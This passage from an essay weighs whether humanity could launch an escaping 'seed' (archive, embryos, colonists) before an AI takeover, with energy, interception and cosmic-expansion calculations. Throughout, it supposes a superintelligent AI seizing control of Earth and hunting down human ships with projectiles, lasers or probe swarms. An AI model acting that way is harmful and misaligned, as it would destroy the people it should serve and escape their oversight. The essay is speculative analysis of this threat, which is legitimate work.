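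Even if someone revived Starshot, its sails could carry only an archive and would have no way to stop. A 100-gram archive would need a bigger sail and more laser time, but it is the only seed from the previous section that such a system could plausibly launch in one piece.

### The energy needed

Well below the speed of light, the energy of a moving ship is half its mass times the square of its speed. For 1,000 tonnes at 0.1c:

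½ × 10⁶ kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules

Millis puts world energy production in 2007 at 5.0 × 10²⁰ joules, and the figure is now around 6 × 10²⁰ a year. The ship would therefore need as much energy as people use in nine months, even with no losses. The table gives the same calculation for the payloads in the previous section. The last column includes the fuel a fusion rocket would need to brake, which brings the total to 3.3 tonnes for every tonne delivered. These rough estimates leave out the weight of engines and sails.

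| Payload | Mass delivered | Energy to reach 0.1c | Energy with braking fuel on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 100 grams | a large power station for half a day | the same station for under two days |
| Digital minds with a computer | 260 tonnes | 10 weeks of world energy use | 8 months |
| Embryos with machine caretakers | 850 tonnes | 8 months | 2 years |
| 100 adults with frozen embryos | 10,000 tonnes | 7.5 years | 25 years |
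| 1,000 people | 100,000 tonnes | 75 years | 250 years |

Real launches would take more energy than the table shows. A laser sail accelerating to 0.1c turns only about a tenth of the light energy that hits it into motion, so every figure would be about ten times higher for a sail.

Slower ships need far less energy, because kinetic energy scales with the square of the speed. Accelerating 1,000 tonnes to 0.01c would use only about three days of world energy consumption, and braking would need very little fuel. The trip to Proxima Centauri would then take 420 years, which may not matter for an archive but would be hard on a crew.

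Millis estimated when people would have enough energy for such launches. His smallest colony ship carries 500 people at 50 tonnes each, half of Hein's allowance. It has no destination and only has to escape the Sun's gravity, which he takes to require a speed of 42 kilometres a second and 2.3 × 10¹⁶ joules. He also considered a 10-tonne probe that would travel to Alpha Centauri at 0.06c and stop there. He assumed that world energy production would keep growing at 1.89 percent a year and that a launch would get a little over one millionth of it, the same share of American energy that the Space Shuttle got in its peak year. Even with a perfectly efficient engine, the colony ship could not leave until about 2200, or the probe until about 2500. Varying the growth rate by up to one standard deviation puts the colony ship's date anywhere between 2106 and 4220.

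The late dates come mostly from the tiny share. The colony ship needs less energy than the world uses in half an hour, and a society that expected to lose control of the planet would presumably spend more on escaping than the United States spent on the Shuttle. But a ship that barely escapes the Sun keeps slowing down as it leaves. It would take about 12 years to reach Neptune's orbit and more than a million years to travel one light year (calculated from Millis's speed). On any timescale that mattered to the people on board, it would be a space habitat in the outer solar system.

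So energy does not rule out a slow launch or a very small one, but construction time is a harder limit. New Horizons, which carried no passengers and needed no new engine, launched a little over four years after NASA selected the mission. The International Space Station, the heaviest object people have assembled in space, weighs about 420 tonnes, and most of its construction took from 1998 to 2011.

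### How long people may have

The most alarming recent forecast leaves no time for projects like these. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, concluded that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, the author who expected an AI replacement for top researchers soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

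The main reason for the change was a report in which the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any errors would change the conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

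Sceptics have good answers to parts of this. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the obstacle comes afterwards, for example in collecting data from fields where an AI cannot practise on a computer, and METR's report has no evidence on that. He also doubts the productivity figures behind some accounts of the speed-up. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98 percent of its researchers rather than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a similar question imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

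The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader objection based on what has happened in software. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need people, and it is unclear how much the software's users benefit. He expects the same in research, because people will keep the parts of the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

Larger surveys also point to later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought it 80 percent likely that AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039. But the survey closed in May, well before METR's report, and the panel was already underestimating progress. It expected the best AI at the end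 of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, with an 80 percent success rate, and a model passed three hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most.

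None of these dates is for a takeover, since an AI might be superhuman for years before it could seize control, or people might keep it under control for good. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates the arrival of superintelligence from the point of no return and from a visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge. The deadline for a launch is the point of no return, so a government that waited to see a takeover before launching a seed would probably be too late.

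Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistic that people will pass that point during 2027. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He advises making plans that don't depend on having more time than that, but that still work if events take longer. This is a reason to launch a simple seed soon while continuing to work on a better one.

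### The wait calculation

Without the threat of a takeover, the usual advice is to wait. In a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find it full of people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap, in which civilisations may put off leaving as long as they expect a later ship to overtake the one they could build now. He showed that there is still a best time to leave if speeds grow steadily, because waiting brings the arrival date forward at first but eventually pushes it back.

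The rule for two ships is simple. Suppose one leaves now at speed v₁, and another leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later ship arrives first if:

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

A ship travelling at 0.05c takes 84 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and one at 0.1c takes 42. The faster ship arrives first if it leaves less than 42 years after the slower one. Longer trips justify longer waits, because the same gain in speed saves more time over a greater distance.

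If speeds grow steadily, making the same comparison one year at a time gives the best launch date. Waiting a year delays the launch by a year, but if speeds double every 15 years, it also shortens the trip by about 4.6 percent. That saves more than a year only if the trip is longer than about 22 years, so Heller finds no gain from waiting once a trip takes less than that. A civilisation that could already reach its target in 100 years would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then travelling for 22, for a total of 55. The same formula gives a wait of about 176 years for a trip to Proxima Centauri if speeds start at Voyager's.

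Kennedy assumed much slower growth. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that the best time to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, is about 635 years from now, for a trip of 145 years. Heller gives Kennedy's total as 712 years from 2006. The two accounts don't match, but both put the date centuries beyond any forecast of superintelligence.

A takeover changes the wait calculation because a ship that has not left by then may never leave. Suppose a ship at 0.01c could depart in 10 years and one at 0.1c in 40 (both dates are invented, and the first is optimistic). The fast ship would reach Proxima Centauri 82 years from now and the slow one 430 years from now, so the calculation favours waiting for the fast ship. The table adds a fixed chance of takeover in each year.

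| Yearly chance of takeover | Slow ship leaves in time | Fast ship leaves in time | Survival odds the slow ship needs, as a share of the fast ship's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last column shows how much worse the slow ship's chances after launch could be before waiting for the fast one became the better choice. At a 1 percent yearly risk, roughly what someone might infer from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the slow ship must be nearly as likely to survive as the fast one to be the better choice. At 20 percent, it is the better choice even if it is hundreds of times less likely to survive, but neither ship is likely to leave, and even the slow one has only about a one in nine chance.

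The incentive trap also matters less for a seed than for a settler who wants to arrive first. If a later human ship overtakes the seed, people on Earth survived long enough to build that ship, and little is lost except the cost of the seed. It would matter if the AI overtook the seed, and the AI could use everything it learned after the launch to do so.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion about rival groups of people. The group with more resources can match each of its rival's launches at a higher speed, so it can wait until its technology has matured. Waiting hurts the weaker group, so he suggests it may do better to launch early and in secret. People would soon be in the weaker group's position if they faced a superintelligence.

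According to Centauri Dreams, Kennedy thought it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery in one field was unlikely to change the overall rate of growth much. Advanced AI might be the exception. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology, including spacecraft, would fit into each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work. If the answer is many, a good starship might be only a few years away. But people would have to build it when a takeover is most likely, probably with help from the AI they want to escape.

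### What could leave by the end of 2031

An archive would be easy to launch. Each Voyager probe already carries one, a gold-plated record of sounds, music and pictures from Earth. A team could build a new one in a year or two and send it to the Moon as extra cargo, or out of the solar system like New Horizons. A small freezer of embryos or other human cells could travel the same way, though it would need power, cooling and more shielding. It would have no way to turn an embryo into a child, so, like an archive, it would depend on someone finding it.

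A few people might reach Mars or live on the Moon before a takeover. They would need regular supplies from Earth, and would probably die if the takeover cut them off. A settlement that could survive without Earth will take much longer to build. Musk wrote in February 2026 that a self-growing city on the Moon might take less than ten years and one on Mars more than twenty, but his projects have usually taken longer than he predicted.

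No payload that could restart humanity by itself could leave for another star within five years. Starship, the largest rocket available, is meant to lift roughly 100 tonnes into orbit at a time, so the ship with a hundred adults would need about 100 flights for its cargo and living space, not counting fuel. It also needs an engine that does not exist. The lighter seeds depend on other missing technology. Embryo ships need artificial wombs and machines that can raise children, digital minds need a way to copy a brain, and no one has even designed a 30-gram replicator.

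Timing also limits what can go to Mars, because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months. After the current launch window, the next two come around the end of 2028 and early in 2031. If a superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028 and takes over soon afterward, both windows could be too late.

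## Whether the seed can be overtaken

A seed launched with today's rockets would travel at roughly Voyager 1's speed, and almost anything an AI sent after it would be faster. How far the seed got before being overtaken would depend on its speed, the pursuer's speed and its head start.

### The interception distance

Suppose a seed leaves Earth at speed v, and a pursuer leaves T years later at a higher speed u. The seed is then a distance vT away. The pursuer closes that gap at a speed of u − v, so the chase lasts vT/(u − v). Multiplying by the pursuer's speed gives the distance from Earth at which they meet:

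D = uvT/(u − v)

If speeds are fractions of c and T is in years, D is in light years. Relativity does not change the result as long as an observer near the Sun measures both speeds. The formula assumes that both craft reach full speed instantly. According to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026), the fusion ship Daedalus would have fired its engines for four years to reach 0.12c. A seed that accelerated evenly over four years would lose about two years of its head start.

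The table uses a head start of 30 years.

| Seed | Pursuer | Seed's distance when the pursuer leaves | Length of the chase | Distance from Earth where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s | 0.5c | 108 AU | 30 hours | 108 AU |
| 0.01c | 0.5c | 0.3 light years | 7 months | 0.31 light years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 3 light years | 7.5 years | 3.75 light years |
| 0.5c | 0.8c | 15 light years | 50 years | 40 light years |
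| 0.8c | 0.99c | 24 light years | 126 years | 125 light years |

A thirty-year head start is a generous assumption. It includes the years between the launch and the takeover, which may be few, and the years the AI then needs to build something that can chase the seed.

The head start gives a seed travelling at Voyager's speed almost no protection. After 30 years the seed is more than three times as far away as Neptune, and a pursuer at half the speed of light covers that distance in little more than a day. Even a craft moving at 100 kilometres a second would catch the seed in about six years, and Bailer-Jones thinks solar sails that first swing close to the Sun could reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres a second. Voyager 1 itself was 172 AU away in November 2026, after almost 50 years of flight, and a pursuer at half the speed of light could reach it in two days.

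The pursuer catches a seed travelling at 0.1c after 3.75 light years, just short of Proxima Centauri at 4.2. At 0.12c, the seed would reach the star about three years before the pursuer. At 0.1c, a head start of 35 years would get it there about a year ahead, and with 39 years it would arrive first even if the pursuer moved at almost the speed of light. But the passengers would have very little time to settle in before the pursuer arrived.

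An AI could also beat the seed to its destination without chasing it, or even knowing that it existed. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) expect groups competing in deep space either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. They point out that a mass expansion could also prevent others from escaping. If an AI sent probes to every nearby star at 0.5c, a seed travelling at 0.1c with a 30-year head start would arrive first only at stars closer than 3.75 light years, and no star except the Sun is that close. With the same head start, a seed travelling at 0.5c would beat an expansion at 0.8c to any star within 40 light years, which gives it about a thousand to choose from.

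It should pick a close one. Turning the wait calculation around gives the seed's remaining lead when it reaches a star at distance L:

lead = T − L × (1/v − 1/u)

The seed, travelling at 0.5c, would reach Proxima Centauri about 27 years before a pursuer travelling at 0.8c. It would be 15 years ahead at a star 20 light years away, and the two would arrive together at 40 light years. The further the seed travels, the less time it has at its destination before the pursuer arrives.

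### What a fast pursuer would take

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to launch probes to other galaxies at these speeds. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, would accelerate each probe, so the probe would carry fuel only for braking. Each rocket in their table would deliver a 30-gram replicator, and the heavier probes would be almost entirely braking fuel.

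| Engine for braking | Launch speed | Mass at launch | Energy of motion | Equivalent in world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 4.87 × 10²⁰ joules | 10 months |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules | 18 months |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ joules | 40 hours |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kilogram | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules | 8 hours |

(The last energy figure is ten times larger in their paper, apparently because of a misprint, since their total for all the launches fits the smaller number.) They assume that the launcher wastes half the energy it receives, so the real demand would be twice as high. The antimatter probe seems to need little energy only because antimatter is such a concentrated fuel. Making the fuel would take at least another 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, and nobody can make or store anywhere near enough antimatter.

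Armstrong and Sandberg would power launches on a huge scale with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They would build it out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into mirrors and engines. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. They assume that half the planet's material is usable, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting it, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under those assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of it in the last four years. Half the planet's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

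The finished swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy in about six hours at most. In a talk about the same work, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) called the 31-year schedule unrealistically slow and thought 15 years or less more likely. He said the other details are unimportant as long as each generation of collectors helps build the next, because growth is then exponential. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a re-run of the model by someone who thinks people or machines are unlikely to dismantle Mercury. They considered using asteroids for material and placing the swarm much closer to the Sun, but kept the results private, partly out of concern about showing that swarms are easier to build than people had thought.

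The dispute hardly matters for a single pursuer. Launching the 35-tonne probe at 0.5c would take about 10²¹ joules, including the launcher's losses. By a rough estimate, collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, with the efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, could gather that much energy in a year if they covered about 10,000 square kilometres. That is less than a trillionth of the full swarm's area, so an AI could build them early in the swarm's construction. If the pursuer left 12 years after the seed instead of 30, it would catch a seed travelling at 0.1c only 1.5 light years from Earth.

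This holds only if the replicator weighs 30 grams. If it weighs 500 tonnes, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, and brakes with a fusion engine, launching it at 0.5c would take as much energy as the world now uses in almost 8,000 years, even with a perfect launcher (calculated from their figures). An AI would then need a sizeable swarm before it could send anything to occupy the seed's destination. But a pursuer meant only to destroy the seed would not need a replicator.

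### Why the seed has to stop

At low speeds, the rocket equation given earlier for braking takes a simpler form, which applies equally to speeding up:

Δv = vₑ × ln(Mᵢ/M_f)

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, and Mᵢ and M_f are the rocket's masses before and after the burn. Because of the logarithm, doubling the change in speed squares the ratio of the masses. Bailer-Jones gives the example of a rocket that must start with 100 tonnes for every tonne that flies past a star. To stop there, it must start with 10,000 tonnes for each tonne that arrives, because it also has to burn fuel to accelerate its braking fuel.

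An external launcher would spare the ship from carrying fuel to speed up, but the fuel needed to slow down is still a severe problem. For each tonne it delivers, a fusion ship must begin braking with a mass of 670 tonnes if it is travelling at 0.5c, or about 450,000 tonnes at 0.8c. The ship with a hundred adults and frozen embryos, which delivers 10,000 tonnes, would therefore need a mass of 6.7 million tonnes when launched at 0.5c. Its kinetic energy would equal more than 150,000 years of world energy use at the present rate.

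A weapon does not have to stop, and its speed does the damage. One kilogram moving at 0.5c carries as much energy as the world uses in 12 minutes. A large power station could supply that in less than a year, even with a launcher that wasted half of it. If the projectile struck a seed travelling at 0.1c, it would release about as much energy as two million tonnes of TNT. (These figures are rough estimates from the same equations.)

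People have to accelerate a massive ship and its braking fuel, while the AI might need only a small projectile. People therefore could not launch the 0.5c and 0.8c seeds in the first table with anything like their present resources, unless the payload were tiny.

A ship could get around the rocket equation by braking with a magnetic sail. Bailer-Jones says that such a sail would measure tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes even with new light materials, which makes it useless for a tiny probe but possible for a heavy ship. A crewed seed would therefore have an advantage over a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong describes another method, which he credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. The ship could fire its payload backwards from a gun, or release it with a sail and slow it with a laser from the main ship. The payload then doesn't have to carry its own fuel, which avoids the huge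 growth in mass.

If one of these methods removed all the braking fuel, the ship with a hundred adults would still need about 230 years of world energy to reach 0.5c. The energy needed for the projectile would not change. Better brakes would make the seed more practical, but it would still need far more energy than the projectile.

The projectile would still have to hit the seed. By a rough estimate, if a seed at 0.1c changed its sideways speed by just 10 metres a second when the pursuer set out, it would be more than two million kilometres off its old course by the time the pursuer caught up, about six times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The pursuer would cross that distance in about 20 seconds, so it would have to find the seed much earlier and steer towards it. It would need good sensors and fuel for steering, or help from Earth if the AI knew where to look, and would be heavier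 than a bare lump of metal.

A seed that can dodge in open space still has to slow down somewhere with sunlight and raw material. If there are only a few suitable stars in its direction of travel, the AI can send replicators to all of them and wait. Those replicators must brake, so they take more resources to send than projectiles, but they don't have to hit anything.

### A race against a richer opponent

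Sandberg's rival groups are more evenly matched. He assumes that both have mature technology and can turn matter completely into energy. If a group makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest to energy to launch them, the probes reach a speed of:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

A group that turns 80 percent of its matter into probes can launch them at 0.6c. A group with twice as much matter can build the same probes from 40 percent of it and launch them at about 0.92c. So the second group can send the same number of probes to the same places and reach each one first.

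The poorer group can respond by giving up most destinations and putting all its energy into a few very fast probes. But if the richer group sees this, it can do the same and still win, although it may lose some other destinations for a while. This result depends on transparency, meaning each group knows what the other is doing. If the richer group doesn't know where the seed went, it can't match the launch.

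Sandberg's groups start at the same time, whereas a seed would have a head start. But the resources would be far more unequal than in his examples, because once the seed had left, it would have only what it carried, while the AI could draw on the whole solar system.

The pursuer doesn't always have to leave immediately, either. In another of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group controls 80 percent of a solar system's resources and launches directly towards a target 200 light years away. At 0.83c, it takes 240 years to arrive. The weaker group can reach only 0.55c, so flying directly would take it 361 years. It settles nearby stars first, gathers their resources and then launches much faster probes, which reach the target 214 years after the start, 26 years ahead of its rival. The plan fails if the group gathers for less than seven years, which adds too little speed, or for more than 40,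 which puts it too far behind.

The weaker group wins only because the stronger group ignores the nearby stars, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. A seed could copy the weaker group's strategy only if an AI with far more resources left those stars alone for decades. The strategy also fails if new resources take too long to put to use, and he and Armstrong had earlier put that time at about 40 years.

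The AI could also build up its power before giving chase, but this would help only against very fast seeds, which people are least able to launch. Suppose the seed left ten years ago, and the AI could either launch a pursuer at 0.5c now or spend 31 years building a Dyson swarm and then launch one at 0.99c. If the seed travels at 0.1c, the immediate pursuer would catch it in two and a half years. If the AI waited for the swarm, the seed would reach Proxima Centauri about three years before the faster pursuer. If the seed travels at 0.45c, the immediate pursuer would need 90 years to catch it, while waiting would cut this to 65 years, including the time spent building. An AI that was unsure which to choose could launch a pursuer immediately and build the swarm as well.

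### The common speed limit

More resources stop helping once a probe reaches the highest speed it can survive. The thin gas and dust between the stars are dangerous at high speed. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), a plan for sending small probes past the nearest star, estimates that a probe travelling edge-on at 0.2c would hit a dust grain every 3.2 seconds on average. Each impact would release about 0.04 joules, as much as a one-gram weight dropped from four metres. Erosion over the voyage would total about half a millimetre. Simulations that Bailer-Jones cites suggest that at 0.05 to 0.1c, a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains, but nobody has tested this at those speeds.

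Large grains are rarer but could destroy a ship. Sandberg estimates the speed limit they impose by comparing the energy of one impact with the energy that holds the probe together:

γ = 1 + km/(m_d × c²)

In this formula, m is the probe's mass, m_d is the grain's mass, and k is the energy needed to break up a kilogram of the probe, about 66 million joules for diamond. The factor γ, equal to 1/√(1 − v²/c²), rises slowly at first and then without limit as the speed v approaches c. For a grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram, about a tenth of a millimetre across, the speed limit is 0.13c for a 30-gram probe, 0.63c for a one-kilogram probe and 0.91c for a five-kilogram probe (calculated from Sandberg's formula). A probe weighing several tonnes could travel very close to the speed of light.

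This favours a heavy seed over a tiny weapon, but perhaps not by much. Sandberg considers the limit almost irrelevant compared with the demands of braking, because such large grains are very scarce on the usual estimates of dust sizes, though he notes that newer results suggest there may be more of them. An AI could also send several projectiles and accept that some would not arrive.

The gas sets a higher speed limit. At 0.87c, hydrogen strikes the front of a ship with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg calls this "a rather nasty proton beam". He suggested that very fast travellers might do better to leave the flat disc of the galaxy, where most of the dust and gas lies, but the disc is about 3,000 light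 years thick, so this would not help a seed during its first few hundred light years. Sandberg later calculated that a metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, and that a long, thin cylinder could go faster.

If a seed and its pursuer have the same speed limit, and the seed is already travelling at it, then u equals v and the interception formula has no solution, so the pursuer can never overtake the seed in flight. A seed travelling slightly below the limit can be overtaken, but only after a long chase. With a head start of 30 years, a seed at 0.98c would travel about 2,900 light years before a pursuer at 0.99c caught it.

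But the limit may not be the same for both. A solid projectile can withstand radiation that would kill a crew or damage frozen embryos. The AI can also take more risks. For the longest journeys between galaxies at 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg would launch 40 probes to each destination so that at least one arrived. An AI might accept losing the other 39, but people with one ship would have to fly it much more cautiously.

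Light is faster than any seed, and Bailer-Jones warns that a laser powerful enough to launch a starship could serve as a weapon. But the beam spreads as it travels. A 100-gigawatt laser sent through a kilometre-wide array of telescopes would deliver only about 20 millionths of a watt per square metre to a seed three light years away, which is harmless. A complete Dyson swarm could supply a thousand trillion times as much power. By a rough estimate, an AI that could focus even a small part of that power on the right spot could burn up a seed at that distance. The seed's survival would then depend on the AI not knowing where it was.

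Only a very small seed could reach the common speed limit with the energy people could plausibly supply. Launching the five-kilogram antimatter probe would take less than four days of present world energy use, including the launcher's losses but not the energy needed to make the probe's fuel. Its 30-gram replicator might carry digital minds. People would need replicators, uploaded minds and antimatter engines before the takeover, and they currently have none of these.

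The seed eventually has to stop, and then its only advantage is its head start. *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on spreading between galaxies, points out that if two probes travel at the same speed but leave at different times, the earlier one can claim only the region that its own probes reach before the later one arrives. A seed with a 30-year lead could spread at most 30 light years from its new star before the pursuer got there, and in practice much less, because it would first have to build new probes.

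What the seed could do in those 30 years depends mostly on how quickly its machines copied themselves. Freitas's replicator needs 500 years to make one copy, so it would still be making its first. Settlers who arrived as adults might have raised one generation of children. A replicator as fast as the machines in the Mercury plan could have almost finished a Dyson swarm and might be able to defend itself.

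Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a place that someone else has already claimed. Defenders who can turn matter into energy could destroy their own resources before an invader got them, leaving the invader worse off. This might protect the seed from an AI that only wanted its raw materials. An AI that wanted to eliminate a future rival would be less discouraged, since the defenders would weaken themselves by destroying their resources. To stay out of the AI's reach permanently, the seed would have to keep moving at the speed limit or stop somewhere that the expansion of space had put beyond the reach of later craft.

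## Whether the expansion of the universe offers a permanent escape

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. If that continues, every galaxy outside our neighbourhood will eventually be too far away for anything launched from here to reach. A seed that got to such a galaxy would be permanently safe from any pursuer that left too late, however fast it travelled.

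### The reachability horizon

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a number called the scale factor, written a(t). It is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between galaxies have doubled. Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which removes the effect of expansion and so stays nearly constant between two distant galaxies.

Light travels one light year every year, but that covers only 1/a(t) light years of comoving distance. As space expands, light therefore takes longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next. The total comoving distance it can cover, starting now and travelling forever, is:

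R = ∫ c dt / a(t)

On the standard model of cosmology, the scale factor will eventually double every 12 billion years, and the reachability horizon R, the current distance to the farthest galaxies we could still reach, is finite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts R at about 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it. The horizon shrinks by about one light year a year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach annually.

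Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years from here recede faster than light, but the horizon is further away than that. Light can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance because the expansion carries the light along too.

The expansion of the universe does not help a seed that stays within the Local Group, because gravity holds the group's galaxies together and the expansion will never separate them. The group includes the Milky Way, Andromeda and several dozen smaller galaxies. A seed would need about 0.2 percent of the speed of light, some 35 times Voyager 1's speed, just to escape the Milky Way. Even the neighbouring groups will stay within reach for roughly another 150 billion years.

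In his study of rival groups, Sandberg notes that one group can permanently escape another by settling beyond the other's horizon, even at a lower speed if it starts early enough or far enough out. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine fugitives leaving so fast that by the time anyone works out their direction, it is too late to catch them. But an AI that sent probes to every galaxy would not need to know their direction.

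### How far a seed could travel

The expansion also slows anything with mass. A coasting craft's momentum falls in inverse proportion to the scale factor. If it left at 0.99c, it would pass nearby galaxies at 0.96c once cosmic distances had doubled and at 0.57c once they had grown tenfold. It would therefore approach a limit short of the horizon, ever more slowly.

A craft could go further by stopping to refuel and accelerating again. Armstrong calculated for Sandberg that one stop every billion years would extend the reach of a craft launched at 0.5c from 1.24 to 2.31 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light years). With enough stops, the craft would travel at a nearly constant speed. By Ord's rule for that case, a craft travelling at half the speed of light can reach half as far as light can.

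| Speed | Reach after a single launch | Galaxies within that reach | Reach at constant speed | Head start needed for a permanent escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.24 billion parsecs (4.0 billion light years) | 116 million | 8.3 billion light years | 12 billion years |
| 0.8c | 2.33 billion parsecs (7.6 billion light years) | 762 million | 13.2 billion light years | 3.7 billion years |
| 0.99c | 4.09 billion parsecs (13.3 billion light years) | 4.1 billion | 16.3 billion light years | 170 million years |

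The single-launch figures come from Armstrong and Sandberg, who count only bright galaxies. The last column, estimated from Ord's figures, gives the head start that a seed travelling at constant speed would need to settle anywhere that a pursuer moving at almost the speed of light could not reach. Even a seed travelling at 0.99c would have to leave 170 million years before its pursuer, so a 30-year lead helps only if the seed is almost exactly as fast as the pursuer.

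### What a 30-year head start buys

If the seed and the pursuer travel at the same speed, the expansion stretches the seed's lead. Two craft that leave 30 years apart arrive 30 × a years apart, where a is the scale factor at the time of arrival. The table applies this to craft travelling at almost the speed of light, using estimates from Ord's figures.

| Comoving distance of the destination | Seed arrives after | Seed's lead on arrival |
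|---|---|---|
| 8 billion light years | 11 billion years | 60 years |
| 13 billion light years | 27 billion years | 150 years |
| 16 billion light years | 60 billion years | 1,000 years |
| 16.4 billion light years | 90 billion years | 5,000 years |
| The last 30 light years before the horizon | at least 350 billion years | unlimited, because the pursuer never arrives |

Only the case in the last row offers a permanent escape. The horizon shrinks by 30 light years between the two launches, so the seed can reach a shell 30 light years thick that the pursuer cannot. About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so that shell contains about 90 of the 20 billion galaxies. Light would take about 350 billion years to reach the shell's inner edge, or 25 times the present age of the universe, and the travel time grows without limit towards the outer edge. The seed would still find some stars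 shining, since Ord expects new ones to form for a trillion years or more.

A much longer head start would not improve the odds much. Even if the AI took a million years to set out, only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies would be safe from it.

The seed also loses its advantage if the pursuer is very slightly faster. By the rule for comparing an early ship with a later one, the speed difference that cancels a head start T over a distance L, when both craft travel at almost the speed of light, is:

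Δv/c ≈ cT/L

For 30 years and 13 billion light years, this comes to 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ of the speed of light, or 0.7 metres a second, which is slower than walking pace. People would have to match the speed of a superintelligence's best craft to within that margin, using technology from before the takeover.

Reaching the 30-light-year shell would be just as demanding. The seed's average speed would have to be within two billionths of the speed of light, which gives each kilogram as much energy as the world now uses in two and a half years. The seed would also have to keep accelerating to make up for the expansion. If it stopped to refuel early in the voyage, each year it spent there would use up a year of its lead. Building one Dyson swarm on the 31-year Mercury schedule would use up all of it, unless the pursuer had to stop as well. (These are estimates from the same figures.)

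Dust could rule out such journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that if there were ten times as much large dust as they assume, it would be difficult to leave the Local Group at all, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust. By their formula, getting one probe to the furthest galaxies would then take hundreds of trillions of launches instead of 40 (calculated here from their numbers).

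A human crew could survive the journey in principle, because time passes more slowly on a very fast ship. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) considers a rocket that accelerates at a constant 1 g, the strength of Earth's gravity, and then slows down at the same rate. It covers 99 percent of the maximum reachable distance in about 100 years of ship time. But at top speed its kinetic energy is about 14 billion times the energy contained in its mass, and Heyl's calculation leaves out the fuel. Going 99 percent of the way would also not be far enough to escape, because the remaining 1 percent is 165 million light years wide and a 30-year head start protects only the last 30 light years. Covering the full distance would take forever, even by the ship's clock.

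### When signals stop arriving

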